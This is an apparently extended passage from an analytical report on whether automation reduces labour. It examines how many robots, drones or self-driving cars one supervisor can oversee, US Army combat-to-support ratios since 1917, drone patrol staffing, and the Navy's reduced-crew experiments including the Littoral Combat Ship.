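For the same reason, Crandall and Cummings (2007) argue in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* that any prediction must include how well people divide their attention. In their test, participants had eight minutes to collect objects from a maze using simulated robots and get the robots out before the maze blew up. Each robot left inside cancelled out one collected object. On-screen warnings showed which robots needed instructions, but participants still had to decide which to help first.

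### What the supervisor has to do

Published estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12, in large part because the tasks differ. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, gave experienced military drone operators a range of tasks in a simulated control room. The groups were small, but their members did this work for a living, unlike the volunteers in most other experiments.

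In a study by Porat and colleagues, five operators first monitored the technical condition of five drones by comparing readings on a screen with a paper checklist. Checking one drone took five minutes, and tracing a fault to its source took 13. The operators found the work exhausting within an hour and could not imagine adding a sixth drone. After the team redesigned the display to flag abnormal readings and show each drone's condition as a single icon, the same operators managed 15 to 17 drones.

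A further improvement, graphs of how each reading had changed, allowed operators to trace most faults in under five minutes. But they spent more time on diagnosis, and the number of drones each could supervise fell again, to ten. A tool can therefore improve supervision while reducing fan-out.

Running missions was much harder than checking readings. Porat and colleagues found that ten operators managed well with two drones that moved as a pair, keeping a moving target locked in view 42% of the time, compared with 31% with a single drone. The same operators then had to use three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended.

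Software tools helped, but a lone operator still missed slightly more vehicles than a team. One operator with three drones and a set of such tools missed 3% of the vehicles entering or leaving a building, while a team of three without the tools missed 1%. However, the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the lone operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the task instead of three and a half. With four drones, some lone operators ignored one of them.

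Fan-out can also be below 1. Porat and colleagues had pairs of operators control a single ground robot patrolling a fence, with one navigating and the other watching for hazards. When one person did both jobs, the share of obstacles missed rose from 3% to 6%, and the time to identify a hazard on the fence rose from three seconds to nine. Only three people attempted the solo version, so the figures are rough. But a firm that insisted on the better performance from a machine needing this much attention would employ two supervisors in place of one guard.

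The fan-out formula has no term for interactions between machines, which create additional tasks for the supervisor. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants coped reasonably well with three drones but found it harder to control more than six, partly because the drones' activities affected one another. The number of pairs that might need coordinating rises from three with three drones to 15 with six. Participants could reduce this work by grouping drones into teams and directing each team as a unit.

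The same distinction between tasks matters for self-driving cars. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, asked 24 people to watch simulated cars and hand any that needed help to a separate remote operator. Participants watched three, five, seven or nine cars for 15 minutes at a time. They did best with five to seven and could handle nine temporarily without a significant drop in performance. With only three, they tended to micromanage and handed over cars that needed no help.

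Bogg and Birrell (2026) examined these needless interventions more closely in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* Participants were more likely to step in the longer a car stood still, and more than half of the needless interventions involved cars that had stopped to pick up or drop off passengers. The escalation rate therefore depends on the supervisor as well as the machine. Each needless intervention also takes up the time of whoever handles it.

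A staffing plan based on five to seven cars per person would understate the staff needed, because that figure leaves out the operators who intervene. In the experiment, each car encountered a situation that might call for help about once every ten minutes, so seven cars would encounter 42 an hour. If a remote operator spent two minutes on each, the work would take 84 minutes every hour and require 1.4 operators in addition to the person watching. That is about three cars per person. A real service should need far fewer operators to intervene, because a car that needed help so often would not be ready for commercial use.

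### Watching for rare events

These experiments kept people busy, but supervising a reliable machine is difficult for a different reason, because the supervisor may watch for hours before anything goes wrong. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s. In Norman Mackworth's clock test of 1948, participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps for two hours and responded whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Performance did not decline when participants alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

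People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target, much as a baggage screener does. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. More reliable machines fail less often, but their supervisors may be more likely to miss each failure.

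It is less certain how far this applies to remote supervision. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* raises the theoretical possibility that operators who receive few requests become less vigilant. An operator who only has to answer an alarm does not need to spot a faint signal, so poor vigilance matters most when a machine fails without detecting the failure. People may add little protection in those cases. Bogg and Birrell's participants largely followed the car's own assessment, intervening 92% of the time when it asked for help and holding back 94% of the time when it did not. This is sensible when the assessment is right. Long quiet periods can also erode the skills an operator needs to take over.

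Vigilance affects staffing through rest breaks and second observers. Ordinary shifts do not change the proportion of labour saved, because drivers work shifts too. A job that someone must be doing at all times takes up 168 hours a week, which requires 4.8 employees if each works 35 hours a week after holidays and training. At a fan-out of 12, supervising 12 cars around the clock therefore takes 4.8 supervisors, or one on the payroll for every 2.5 cars, while driving them would take about 58 drivers.

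Extra rest changes the ratio of supervisors to drivers, because it applies only to supervisors. If supervisors alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour off and had no other duties, the 12 cars would need 9.6 supervisors instead of 4.8. Adding a second observer at all times would raise that to 19.2, a third of the number of drivers. If each observer missed 30% of failures independently, the two together would miss only 9%. In practice they would probably overlook some of the same difficult cases, so the second observer would improve safety less than this suggests.

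### From the laboratory to a staffing plan

Laboratory figures probably overstate how many machines of the same reliability one person can supervise in practice. Participants typically worked for minutes at a time, not whole shifts. Olsen and Wood simulated robots that never crashed or fell into holes, and acknowledge that people would trust real robots less and so interrupt them sooner. Remote operators of real cars also face communication delays. *What is worse than a back seat driver* notes that some commercial plans have one remote operator supervising more than 30 vehicles, and argues that the gap between what companies want and what may be appropriate in operation is widening.

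Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, calculate that if a tenth of vehicles were driverless, one remote driver could replace 14,840 human drivers. This figure comes from a model and counts the drivers replaced, not the number of vehicles watched at once, so it cannot be compared directly with a limit of five to seven cars.

The disagreement is mainly about whether a person has to watch the cars continuously. Someone who does can supervise only a handful, however reliable the cars are, whereas someone who only answers requests can supervise more as the cars become more reliable. If each intervention takes 5 minutes, one person can supervise 30 cars if each runs for nearly two and a half hours between requests, and 300 if each runs for about 25 hours. Whether these ratios are achievable depends more on the cars than on human attention, so an experiment that makes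 its cars stop every few minutes cannot test them. The ratios also depend on the cars recognising when they need help. If a regulator or a company decides that the cars cannot do this reliably, people must watch them, and each person can again supervise only a handful.

Even at that limit, automation would save a lot of labour. If each person can watch five to seven cars, a fleet of 600 would need 86 to 120 people watching at any time instead of 600 drivers, plus remote operators to handle the cars the watchers pass on. Supervision alone could cancel the saving only if fan-out fell to about 1, as it did for the ground robot, or if the watching required several layers of extra staff.

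Raising fan-out also saves less labour per car the higher it already is. Going from one car per supervisor to two saves half a supervisor per car, while going from 12 to 24 saves only a twenty-fourth of a supervisor per car. A company with a high fan-out may therefore do better to make repairs cheaper than to raise fan-out further.

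## Military personnel records since 1917

Military personnel records, unlike the fan-out experiments, include repair work and cover many decades. McGrath (2007), in *The Other End of the Spear*, used the US Army's lists of units to calculate the ratio of combat to support personnel, known as the tooth-to-tail ratio, in American deployments from the First World War to Iraq. During those years the Army replaced horses with trucks and put much of its infantry into armoured vehicles.

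### How McGrath counts

McGrath sorts soldiers into four groups according to their unit's main purpose. Combat personnel fight the enemy and include infantry, tank crews, artillery, attack-helicopter units and combat engineers. Logistics personnel supply, transport and repair equipment and provide medical care. Life-support personnel build and run bases. Headquarters personnel command other soldiers or help those who do, and McGrath includes most signals and intelligence units in this group.

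McGrath divides the soldiers within each battalion or larger unit by function, counting an infantry battalion's mechanics as logistics and its staff officers as headquarters. His method misses soldiers whom commanders borrow from combat units for other work, which the Army calls taking them "out of hide". No list records their support work, so the tail may be longer than he calculates.

His other measure is the share of the Army that serves in divisions, the large formations it organises to fight. (Brigades took over this role in the 2000s.) He divides the Army's strength by its number of divisions to get the number of soldiers it takes to field one, then calculates what fraction of them belong to the division itself. In 1945 the Army had about 6.04 million ground troops and 89 divisions, or 67,900 soldiers per division. A standard division had 13,800, so 20% of the troops were in divisions.

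The share of soldiers in divisions is quicker to calculate than the share in combat roles, but it is a cruder measure because divisions have their own clerks and mechanics, and many combat troops serve outside divisions. During the Second World War, General Lesley McNair, who organised the Army's ground forces, kept divisions small and pooled many artillery, tank and engineer units outside them. That is largely why only 20% of the Army was in divisions when 39% of its force in Europe had combat roles.

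The table gives both measures. The row for soldiers in Iraq and Kuwait comes from subtracting contractors from McGrath's totals.

| Deployment | Combat | Logistics and life support | Headquarters | Share of whole Army in divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1918 | 53% | 39% | 8% | 50% |
| Europe, 1945 | 39% | 45% | 16% | 20% |
| Korea and Japan, 1953 | 33% | 43% | 24% | 25% |
| Vietnam, 1968 | 35% | 35% | 30% | 22% |
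| Germany, 1974 | 27% | 35% | 38% | 28% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 30% | 42% | 28% | 44% |
| Iraq, 2005, soldiers only | 40% | 36% | 24% | 35% |
| Iraq and Kuwait, 2005, soldiers only | 34% | 42% | 24% | 35% |
| Iraq and Kuwait, 2005, with contractors | 25% | 57% | 18% | 35% |

The two measures moved in opposite directions between 1945 and 1991. The share of the Army in divisions more than doubled, while the combat share of its deployed forces fell from 39% to 30%, partly because the Army moved formerly separate units into its divisions and some support units into the reserves. Share and total also diverged, as they did in the hypothetical firm. Support personnel made up 61% of the force in Europe in 1945 and 75% of the force in Iraq and Kuwait in 2005, but their number fell from about 1.3 million to about 167,000.

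ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, April 22, 2022* (2022), a post on a military history blog, gives 2.6 noncombat soldiers per combat soldier in the First World War, 4.3 in the Second and 8.1 in 2005. These figures appear to match a table in which McGrath divides the combat troops in one theatre by the strength of the whole Army, so they depend heavily on how much of the Army was in that theatre. The same table implies about 12 to 1 for Korea and 13 to 1 for Vietnam because most of the Army was elsewhere, although the ratio within each of those theatres was about 2 to 1. McGrath also rejects the popular belief that ten soldiers supported each fighter in Vietnam.

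### Headquarters

Headquarters staff mostly supervise people. In 1918 an American infantry battalion of 1,027 soldiers had a headquarters staff of three. Headquarters personnel made up 8% of the force in France, 16% of the force in Europe in 1945 and 38% of the force in Germany in 1974. Between 1945 and 1974 the headquarters share rose by 22 percentage points, while the combat share fell by 12 and the logistics and life support share fell by 10. The noncombat share therefore grew because of headquarters, even though the Army was acquiring more complicated equipment to maintain.

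Much of this growth came from how the Army organised its units. When McNair pooled units outside the divisions, he also replaced many regiments with separate battalions, each of which needed a larger headquarters. In Europe in 1945, these battalion headquarters and the higher headquarters that controlled pooled units accounted for 42% of all headquarters personnel.

Armoured divisions changed in a similar way after the war. In 1945 a division had six tank and infantry battalions with an average of 456 combat soldiers each. By 1974 it had 11, with an average of 385. Its combat personnel increased by only 9%, from 6,180 to 6,710, while its logistics personnel increased by 38% and its headquarters personnel by 133%, from 2,265 to 5,279. The division relied on armoured vehicles in both years, so the change from foot soldiers to machines cannot explain the difference.

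McGrath observes that headquarters grew as communications improved, although some of the growth may be in signals units, whose members operate equipment as well as help commanders. The 1974 peak may also be partly due to the ratchet that Montanari and Adelman describe, in which administration does not shrink along with the rest of an organisation. The Army moved a combat division out of Germany in 1968, but a large support structure built up since 1945 remained.

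The headquarters share then fell to 28% in the Gulf War and 18% in Iraq and Kuwait in 2005. The 2005 figure exaggerates the decline because it includes 58,000 contractors, and McGrath assigns none of them to headquarters, although he accepts that some worked there. Among soldiers alone, the share was 24%, the same as in Korea.

### Supply and repair

McGrath writes that logistics and life support together remained around 45% to 47% of the force after the First World War, but the shares in his tables vary more. They were 45% in 1945, 43% in 1953, 35% in both Vietnam and Germany, and 42% in the Gulf War. Some of this variation has little to do with how many people it takes to maintain a machine. Local support in Germany reduced the number of soldiers the Army needed there, and medical units made up a large part of the logistics force in the Gulf because planners expected heavy casualties.

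Armoured divisions have had more logistics soldiers per combat soldier than infantry divisions. In 1945 an infantry division had 20 logistics soldiers for every 100 combat soldiers, while an armoured division had 36. Infantry divisions in Vietnam in 1968 also had 20, while an armoured division in Germany in 1974 had 46. By 1986 an armoured division had just over 50. These counts leave out the supply and repair units that served several divisions, but they are good evidence that mechanised forces need more support per fighter.

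A tank crew has far more firepower than the same number of riflemen, so the personnel records do not show that mechanised forces need more support for the same fighting power. Calculating support per unit of fighting power would require a measure of military output. The Congressional Budget Office notes in *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021) that there is no agreed way to measure combat capability directly.

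Supply work also grew faster than the number of people doing it. The M1 tank needed three times as much fuel as the M60 it replaced, and between 1970 and 1991 the minimum stock of repair equipment and spare parts rose by a fifth. Logistics personnel as a proportion of the force rose by only about 5%, and McGrath concludes that staffing did not keep up with needs. Some of the gap may reflect greater efficiency, since a larger fuel truck can deliver more with the same driver. But some Army officers considered it a shortage, including John Vann, who complained in 1987 that the Army had never restored its logistics units to Vietnam-era levels.

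### How the Army moved support out of the count

The number of support soldiers depends on how many governments will authorise as well as on how much support the Army needs. In 1974 Congress passed the Nunn Amendment, which cut 18,000 noncombat posts from American forces in Europe. The Army's share of the cut was 12,175 posts, which it could abolish or replace with combat posts.

Congress set the number of posts to cut, and McGrath calculates the resulting percentages. Abolishing the 12,175 Army posts would have raised the combat share in Germany from 27% to 29%, and replacing them with combat posts would have raised it to 34%. He treats 29% to 34% as the minimum range that Congress would accept. The Army chose to replace the posts and sent additional combat brigades to Germany.

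The Army grew from 13.5 divisions in 1974 to 16 in 1976 with almost no change in total strength. It did this largely by moving some logistics and combat units into the reserves. On paper, a smaller share of the Army worked in support, but it would have to call up reservists to support a large operation. Many senior officers thought the cuts had gone too far, and in 1980 the Army's chief of staff, General Edward Meyer, described the Army as "hollow".

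Ordinary planning could have the same effect. Carter (1997), in *The Tooth to Tail Ratio*, explains that planners first decided how many combat units the Army needed, then added support units according to set rules. If the total exceeded the Army's permitted size, they removed support units, although the need for support remained. Civilian employees, contractors and host countries were supposed to fill the gap, but the planning process did not count civilian employees or private firms. Combat soldiers also covered for missing support staff. Carter, an Army officer, was arguing for more support units, so his account is not neutral, but it explains how the number of official support units can fall while the amount of support work stays the same.

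Armies had civilian support long before modern contractors. ACOUP describes the Roman legion as almost entirely combat troops, with craftsmen and engineers who also fought in the battle line, but civilian traders and other camp followers travelled with it. McGrath estimates that 58,000 contractors were working in Iraq in January 2005, 30,000 in logistics and 28,000 in life support, though other estimates of the total differed. Counting these contractors reduces the combat share of the force in Iraq and Kuwait from 34% to 25%.

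Contractors also created work for combat soldiers, who had to protect them. Two combat brigades in Iraq spent most of their time defending large bases and the convoys between them. McGrath reasonably counts these brigades as combat because they had to be ready to fight, but much of their work existed only because the force had a large support tail.

### How much of the change came from machines

The combat share fell from 53% in 1918 to 39% in 1945, a larger drop than in any later interval. McGrath attributes it mainly to motorisation and mechanisation. This is plausible, because trucks and tanks need fuel, spare parts and mechanics. But the share in logistics and life support rose by only six percentage points, from 39% to 45%, while the share in headquarters rose by eight. Conditions also differed between the two wars. In 1918 the Americans joined allies who already had ports, railways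 and depots in France, whereas in 1944 they had to land by force and rebuild much of what they needed.

The 1918 figure is also uncertain. McGrath counts 241,613 engineers outside the divisions as combat troops, but acknowledges that some of them maintained railways and belonged in logistics. Counting all of them as logistics would lower the 1918 combat share to 40%, almost the same as in 1945. The true share is probably between 40% and 53%, so motorisation may have had a much smaller effect than the table suggests.

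Armies needed many support personnel even before they had many motor vehicles, partly because of artillery. ACOUP calculates that a heavy gun in the First World War might fire 14,000 kilograms of shells in a day, so moving shells took many more people than firing them. In 1917, American planners at first expected support units to make up 20% of their force in France, but raised the estimate to 33% by September.

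After 1941 the combat share remained between 25% and 39%, if the 2005 figure includes contractors and the Kuwait base. McGrath fits a line to the figures and finds that the share fell by about 2.2 percentage points from one deployment to the next. That trend depends heavily on the last figure, which includes contractors when the earlier ones do not, although Carter mentions that private firms also supported the war in Vietnam. Among soldiers alone, the division of labour was almost unchanged after half a century of helicopters, guided missiles and computers. The force in Korea and Japan in 1953 was 33% combat, 43% logistics and life support, and 24% headquarters, while the force in Iraq and Kuwait in 2005 was 34%, 42% and 24%.

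Where the theatre's boundary is drawn affects the combat share as much as whether contractors are counted. If McGrath had left out the base in Japan, the combat share in Korea would have been 42% instead of 33%. Small changes in the share between wars are therefore weak evidence that a new technology has increased the demand for support.

The records show that a mechanised army needs many support soldiers, usually about two for each combat soldier. They cannot isolate the effect of autonomy, because tanks and trucks still needed crews and drivers. Testing that effect requires systems that remove or reduce the onboard crew, such as drones and ships with small crews.

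### Counts since 2005

The Congressional Budget Office's count uses the Army's plans for 2021 to 2025 and includes the reserves. Of about 1,016,000 soldiers, 36% were in combat units, 46% in support units and 18% in overhead, which covers recruiting, training and administration. The combat figure is close to McGrath's 35% for the share of the Army in divisions in 2005, but the definitions differ. The budget office counts everyone in a combat brigade, including mechanics, as combat personnel, and counts separate artillery and helicopter brigades as support.

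Many support personnel are still in the reserves. In these plans, 71% of support personnel were reservists, compared with 42% of combat personnel. A count that left out the reserves would therefore put 43% of the Army in combat units.

The amount of support per combat unit changed little between the two most recent editions of the Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure*. In the 2016 edition, an armoured brigade had 4,200 soldiers of its own and 17,450 after adding its share of support units and overhead, a ratio of 4.2. In 2021, the figures were 4,040 and 16,330, a ratio of 4.0. Both counts precede the defence secretary's April 2025 order to streamline the Army's force structure, which the Congressional Research Service's *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals* (2026) describes.

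Contractors remained numerous after 2005. The Department of Defense's *Contractor Support of U.S. Operations in the USCENTCOM Area of Responsibility* (2016) counted about 42,700 in the military region that includes Iraq and Afghanistan. The website POC reposts later editions of this census, which counted 49,652 (*Latest contractor census FY October 2019, contractor support area DoD*) and 21,530 (*DOD Contractor Census, 4th quarter Fiscal Year 2022*). The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that observers have questioned the reliability of the department's contractor data.

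Only part of this workforce maintained equipment. The trade site ClearanceJobs reports that logistics and maintenance together accounted for 31% of contractors in Iraq and Syria and 32% in Afghanistan in one of the quarterly counts. The later fall in contractor numbers also had little to do with automation. As American forces left Afghanistan in 2021, the number of contractors there fell by 54% in one quarter, to 7,795, according to POC.

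## Drones and ships with small crews

Drones and small-crew ships take people out of the machine, unlike the Army's tanks and trucks. The U.S. Air Force moved the pilots of many surveillance aircraft into control rooms on the ground. The U.S. Navy cut the crews of its cruisers and destroyers by about a sixth and designed a new class of warship for a core crew of 40.

### Who works on a drone patrol

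The Air Force measures drone staffing by the combat air patrol, which keeps one aircraft over an area around the clock. A patrol needs about four aircraft, with three generally near the war zone and the fourth at home for training, according to Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems*. According to Air Force figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, a patrol of Predators or Reapers (propeller-driven drones that can carry missiles) takes about 170 people, and a patrol of Global Hawks (larger jets that fly much higher) takes about 260. If each person works 35 hours a week, 170 people can fill about 35 posts around the clock.

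Pilots and the sensor operators who control the cameras make up less than 15% of the staff. Time's breakdown of a Predator patrol includes 76 maintainers and 52 analysts, who search the video for targets.

*Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a report from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), separately puts the staff of a Predator or Reaper patrol at 108, excluding analysts. Adding Time's figure of 52 analysts makes 160, close to the Air Force's 170. Of the 108, 49 work in a control centre at their home base and 59 near the war zone, where they maintain, launch and land the aircraft. The home team has ten pilots and ten sensor operators. The forward team has its own, three of each, because a satellite signal takes about half a second to travel to the aircraft and back, which is too slow for landing by hand.

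Published staffing figures for the Global Hawk differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts some 160 imagery analysts among the aircraft's 260 staff, whereas Time counts 96 analysts and 108 maintainers. Different definitions of an analyst cannot fully explain this, because the first count leaves only 100 people for all other jobs, fewer than Time's maintainers alone. Defense Media Network gives a total of 300, which is large enough to include Time's figures. The counts may come from different dates, or one may include contractors whom the other omits. Analysts are 62% of the staff in Air & Space Forces Magazine's count, but only 32% if Time's 96 analysts belong to a total of 300.

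This staffing doesn't show how much support an autonomous aircraft needs, because Predators and Reapers "don't fly themselves", as Clausen points out in the Air Force article *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*. During a mission, one pilot flies the aircraft while another waits at the launch site in case it has to land early or a replacement has to take off. The fan-out is therefore half an aircraft per pilot. Moving the pilot to the ground duplicated part of the job without automating it.

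Some of the extra staff also made up for hurried development. Time reports that the aircraft began as demonstrations of remote flight, so their designers gave little thought to which tasks a computer could take over. When units used the aircraft for unplanned work, they added people to get around its limitations.

### Comparing drones with crewed aircraft

Navy Matters quotes staffing ratios from General Steven Kwast, then head of the Air Force's training command, whom Pawlyk identified in *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs* (2018). Kwast gave ratios of ten people per drone and 1.5 per crewed aircraft. The first matches the number of home-based pilots that CSIS says it takes to keep one aircraft in the air around the clock. The second looks like the number of crews per aircraft in an ordinary squadron, where most aircraft are on the ground at any given time. A patrol has 13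 pilots for four aircraft, or about three pilots per aircraft, which is more than 1.5 but much less than ten.

CSIS compares personnel costs in Air Force accounts for 2010 to 2017. It leaves out analysts, whom a crewed aircraft collecting the same video would also need. Per aircraft, the Predator cost about as much in personnel as an F-16 fighter, and the Reaper about as much as an F-22. Per flying hour, drones cost much less than crewed surveillance aircraft because each drone flew far more hours. Reapers reached almost 1,500 hours a year, while most crewed surveillance aircraft flew between 400 and 800. If staffing per aircraft were the same, that difference alone would cut labour per flying hour by roughly half to three-quarters.

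This comparison probably overstates the advantage of drones. The crewed aircraft with the highest personnel costs include the E-3 and E-8, large radar aircraft that carry many specialists and do different work from a Reaper. The MC-12, which is crewed, also flew more than 1,500 hours a year for a few years, so heavy use reflects wartime demand as well as the absence of an onboard crew. General Atomics, which makes the Predator and Reaper, helped pay for the study.

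The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* makes a closer comparison, between the Global Hawk and the Navy's P-8, a crewed patrol aircraft. The Global Hawk's recurring costs were about $18,700 per flying hour, 38% less than the P-8's (about $29,900), according to the extract in Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021). The saving shrinks to 17% when the cost of buying the aircraft is included, because CBO expects Global Hawks to have shorter lives. They also crash more often. These costs include more than labour, so they do not show how many people each aircraft needs.

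Neither study counts everyone needed to provide the same coverage with and without a crew on board, but both give some evidence against the strong form of the autonomy paradox. Drones also fly longer missions than crewed aircraft, so they should spend a smaller share of their time travelling to and from the area they watch.

Total support labour still grew, because the Air Force flew much more. Crewed U-2 spy planes flew 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year between 2010 and 2017, while the Global Hawk drone fleet, which does similar work, passed 32,000. Predators and Reapers together reached 385,000 hours in 2017, about six times the total for all crewed surveillance aircraft. CSIS concludes that drones met demand that crewed aircraft could not, and that the drones' staff were added to the existing force.

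This resembles the scale effect in a market, but price played little part. Regional commanders request the patrols, while the Air Force trains and equips the crews. Because commanders do not pay for each extra hour of video, they have little reason to stop asking for more.

### Attempts to reduce drone staffing

Several proposals would have cut the cost of drone staff without reducing their number. In *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, Norton (2016) warned that the armed forces could not sustain their staffing methods as drone fleets grew. The largest savings in the paper came from replacing uniformed personnel with government civilians. Using a mix of uniformed personnel and civilians to launch and land Predators and Reapers would save about $25.7 million over the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan, and using civilians to fly them to and from their patrol areas would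 save another $68.3 million.

Automation could remove some posts. The Army's version of the Predator takes off and lands by itself, and CSIS argues that if the Air Force's aircraft did the same, it could eliminate the pilots and sensor operators at the launch site. That would save six of the 108 people on a patrol. If each home crew could also control two aircraft at once, the Air Force could cut ten of the remaining 20 pilots and sensor operators. Together, these changes would reduce the staff by 15%, or by about 9% if analysts are included, which brings the total to 170. More than half of the 108 are maintainers, and neither change would reduce their work.

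Kwast announced a more ambitious aim in 2018, to get more intelligence with fewer people and less money. The Air Force was then still collecting data to plan how to do this. Its policies were also increasing staffing. In January 2017 it had approved a rule giving drone crews regular periods away from combat for training and rest, which means more crews are needed to sustain the same number of patrols.

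CSIS reports that in September 2019 the Air Force had not filled 20% of its drone pilot posts and 28% of its sensor operator posts. *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, says the training unit was also short of instructors. The Air Force had calculated how many instructors it needed for a course of 49 training days, although the course had grown to 83. By May 2024, officials told GAO that they had enough drone crews. They credited high retention rather than a reduction in the staff each patrol needs.

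### The Navy's "optimal manning" programme

The people who operate a warship also do much of its maintenance. A sailor who stands watch for part of the day may spend the rest cleaning, painting or repairing equipment. A smaller crew therefore leaves less labour for maintenance, even if the technology that replaces the sailors needs no maintenance itself.

The Navy began an experiment with smaller crews, called optimal manning, in October 2001. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010) describes trials on a cruiser, the USS *Mobile Bay*, and a destroyer, the USS *Milius*. The Navy removed the lookouts on each side of the ship in normal conditions, combined several watch duties into one and tried to use the ships' technology more effectively. It extended the changes to other cruisers and destroyers in 2004.

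| Average enlisted sailors per ship | 2001 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruiser, required by the Navy's formula | 383 | 301 | −21% |
| Cruiser, assigned to the ship | 342 | 291 | −15% |
| Destroyer, required by the Navy's formula | 324 | 259 | −20% |
| Destroyer, assigned to the ship | 290 | 240 | −17% |

Part of the fall in requirements came from changes to the formula. In 2002 the Navy lengthened the standard working week at sea from 67 to 70 hours, which reduces the number of sailors needed for a given amount of work by 4%. It also cut a productivity allowance from 20% to between 2% and 8%. If the formula adds this allowance to the measured work, 100 measured hours would once have counted as 120 and would now count as 102 to 108. For work subject to both changes, the calculated requirement would fall by 14% to 19% without any automation. Navy officials told GAO that they had changed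 the standards to bring requirements down to the number of posts the Navy was already funding.

The formula also ignored work in port, which the Navy assumed was lighter than work at sea. Crews on the 11 ships that GAO visited said their work in port was increasing. They had to guard their ships more closely against terrorism, and the Navy had cut the repair units on shore, which returned some of the units' work to the crews. The Navy was therefore reducing support labour on land while also reducing the crews who might have relied on it.

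Total costs did not fall as planned. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that smaller crews lowered personnel costs for most types of ship, but that rising maintenance costs offset the savings. Maintenance backlogs also grew. The Navy concluded in 2010 that the programme had harmed the condition of its ships and began to restore crew sizes.

Navy officials attributed this partly to smaller crews, but also to longer deployments and other factors. GAO did not separate these causes, so it is unclear whether the work removed from the crews came back as repair bills. Costs and backlogs continued to rise for most types of ship after the programme ended. Years of neglected maintenance could explain that, since a small fault can become an expensive one, but so could causes unrelated to crew size. Across ten types of ship, GAO found that annual maintenance costs rose by $1.2 billion between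 2011 and 2020. The Navy had added about 33 ships of these types, yet the ships spent fewer hours under way in total.

Inspection results are also inconclusive. From 2003 to 2007, inspectors judged one of 59 cruisers and destroyers unfit for sustained combat. In 2008 and 2009, they judged six of 26 unfit. GAO thought the annual numbers were too small to establish a trend, and it found no clear trend in serious accidents. Crews said they could no longer prepare for an inspection without help from other ships and shore staff, and this help may have hidden some of the deterioration.

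After a study of how sailors spend their time, the Navy later corrected some of its assumptions and raised the required crew of a destroyer by 32, or about 10%, which implies a crew of roughly 350. If that figure includes officers, it may be close to the requirement in 2001. Filling the posts was harder, and according to GAO, the average shortfall in a surface ship's enlisted crew grew from 8% of the requirement in October 2016 to 15% in September 2020. Some sailors worked more than 100 hours a week, which GAO linked partly to the Navy's unrealistic standard week. Unrecorded overtime of this kind makes a ship appear to need less labour than it does.

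### The Littoral Combat Ship

The Littoral Combat Ship is a better test of small crews, because the Navy designed it for them from the start. It is a small warship for shallow coastal waters, with interchangeable equipment for fighting small boats, clearing mines or hunting submarines. The Navy planned a core crew of 40, plus 15 to 20 sailors to operate this equipment, compared with about 170 sailors on a frigate and about 250 on a destroyer. According to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014), the Navy expected to manage with so few because staff on shore would do the administration, contractors would fly out to do scheduled maintenance, and three crews would take turns on every two ships.

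The Navy tried this in 2013, when it sent the first ship, the USS *Freedom*, to Singapore for ten months. It raised the core crew to 50 for the voyage, but the sailors still had a heavy workload and slept less than Navy standards require. The Navy then made 50 the standard core crew.

Support on shore grew faster. In 2011 the Navy expected to need 271 people on shore for the whole class, but by 2014 the figure was 862. For the 55 ships originally planned, that would be an increase from about five people per ship to about 16. For the 32 ships planned in 2014, 862 people would be about 27 per ship.

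Even so, the ship probably needed fewer uniformed and shore staff than a frigate. Three core crews of 50 for every two ships come to 75 sailors per ship. Adding 15 to 20 for the interchangeable equipment and 16 to 27 on shore brings the total to between 106 and 122, compared with about 170 on a frigate, plus its shore support. But the Littoral Combat Ship total leaves out the contractors who did most of the maintenance, so it is not enough to tell whether the design saved labour overall.

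The Navy had trouble using contractors to maintain these ships. American law generally bars foreign firms from doing some kinds of maintenance on them, so the Navy had to fly American contractors overseas for routine jobs. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2021) examined 18 maintenance orders, with estimated travel costs ranging from a few thousand dollars to more than $1 million. The Navy also lacked the technical data to maintain many of the ship's commercial systems, so it had to involve the manufacturers. Crews who did little maintenance lost the chance to learn it, and Navy Times reports that some could not fix even basic faults.

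The savings were also doubtful. GAO found in 2014 that the annual cost per ship, including its purchase, was approaching or might exceed that of frigates and destroyers with far larger crews. The Department of Defense objected that the older ships looked cheaper than they were because its records for them left out some costs, such as software maintenance.

Estimates of running costs rose too. The Navy's early estimates were about $68 billion to operate and support 55 ships and their equipment, or $1.2 billion per ship over its lifetime. By the time of GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022), the estimate was more than $60 billion for 35 ships, or at least $1.7 billion each. The two estimates use different years' prices and may not cover the same items, so the real increase is smaller than it looks. Some of the expense also came from faults that a larger crew would not have prevented, including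 a transmission defect in one of the ship's two versions.

The Navy has since largely abandoned the original plan. It first set up teams of sailors on shore to take over maintenance from contractors, who had done about 95% of it on the *Independence* version in 2020. Navy Times reports that these teams later did more than 60% of the work. On the *Freedom* version, the Navy increased the crew of each ship from about 40 sailors to more than 90, and they now do 75% of the maintenance. In May 2024 the Navy told GAO that it would drop the shore teams and give every ship a single crew large enough to maintain it, as it does with its other ships.

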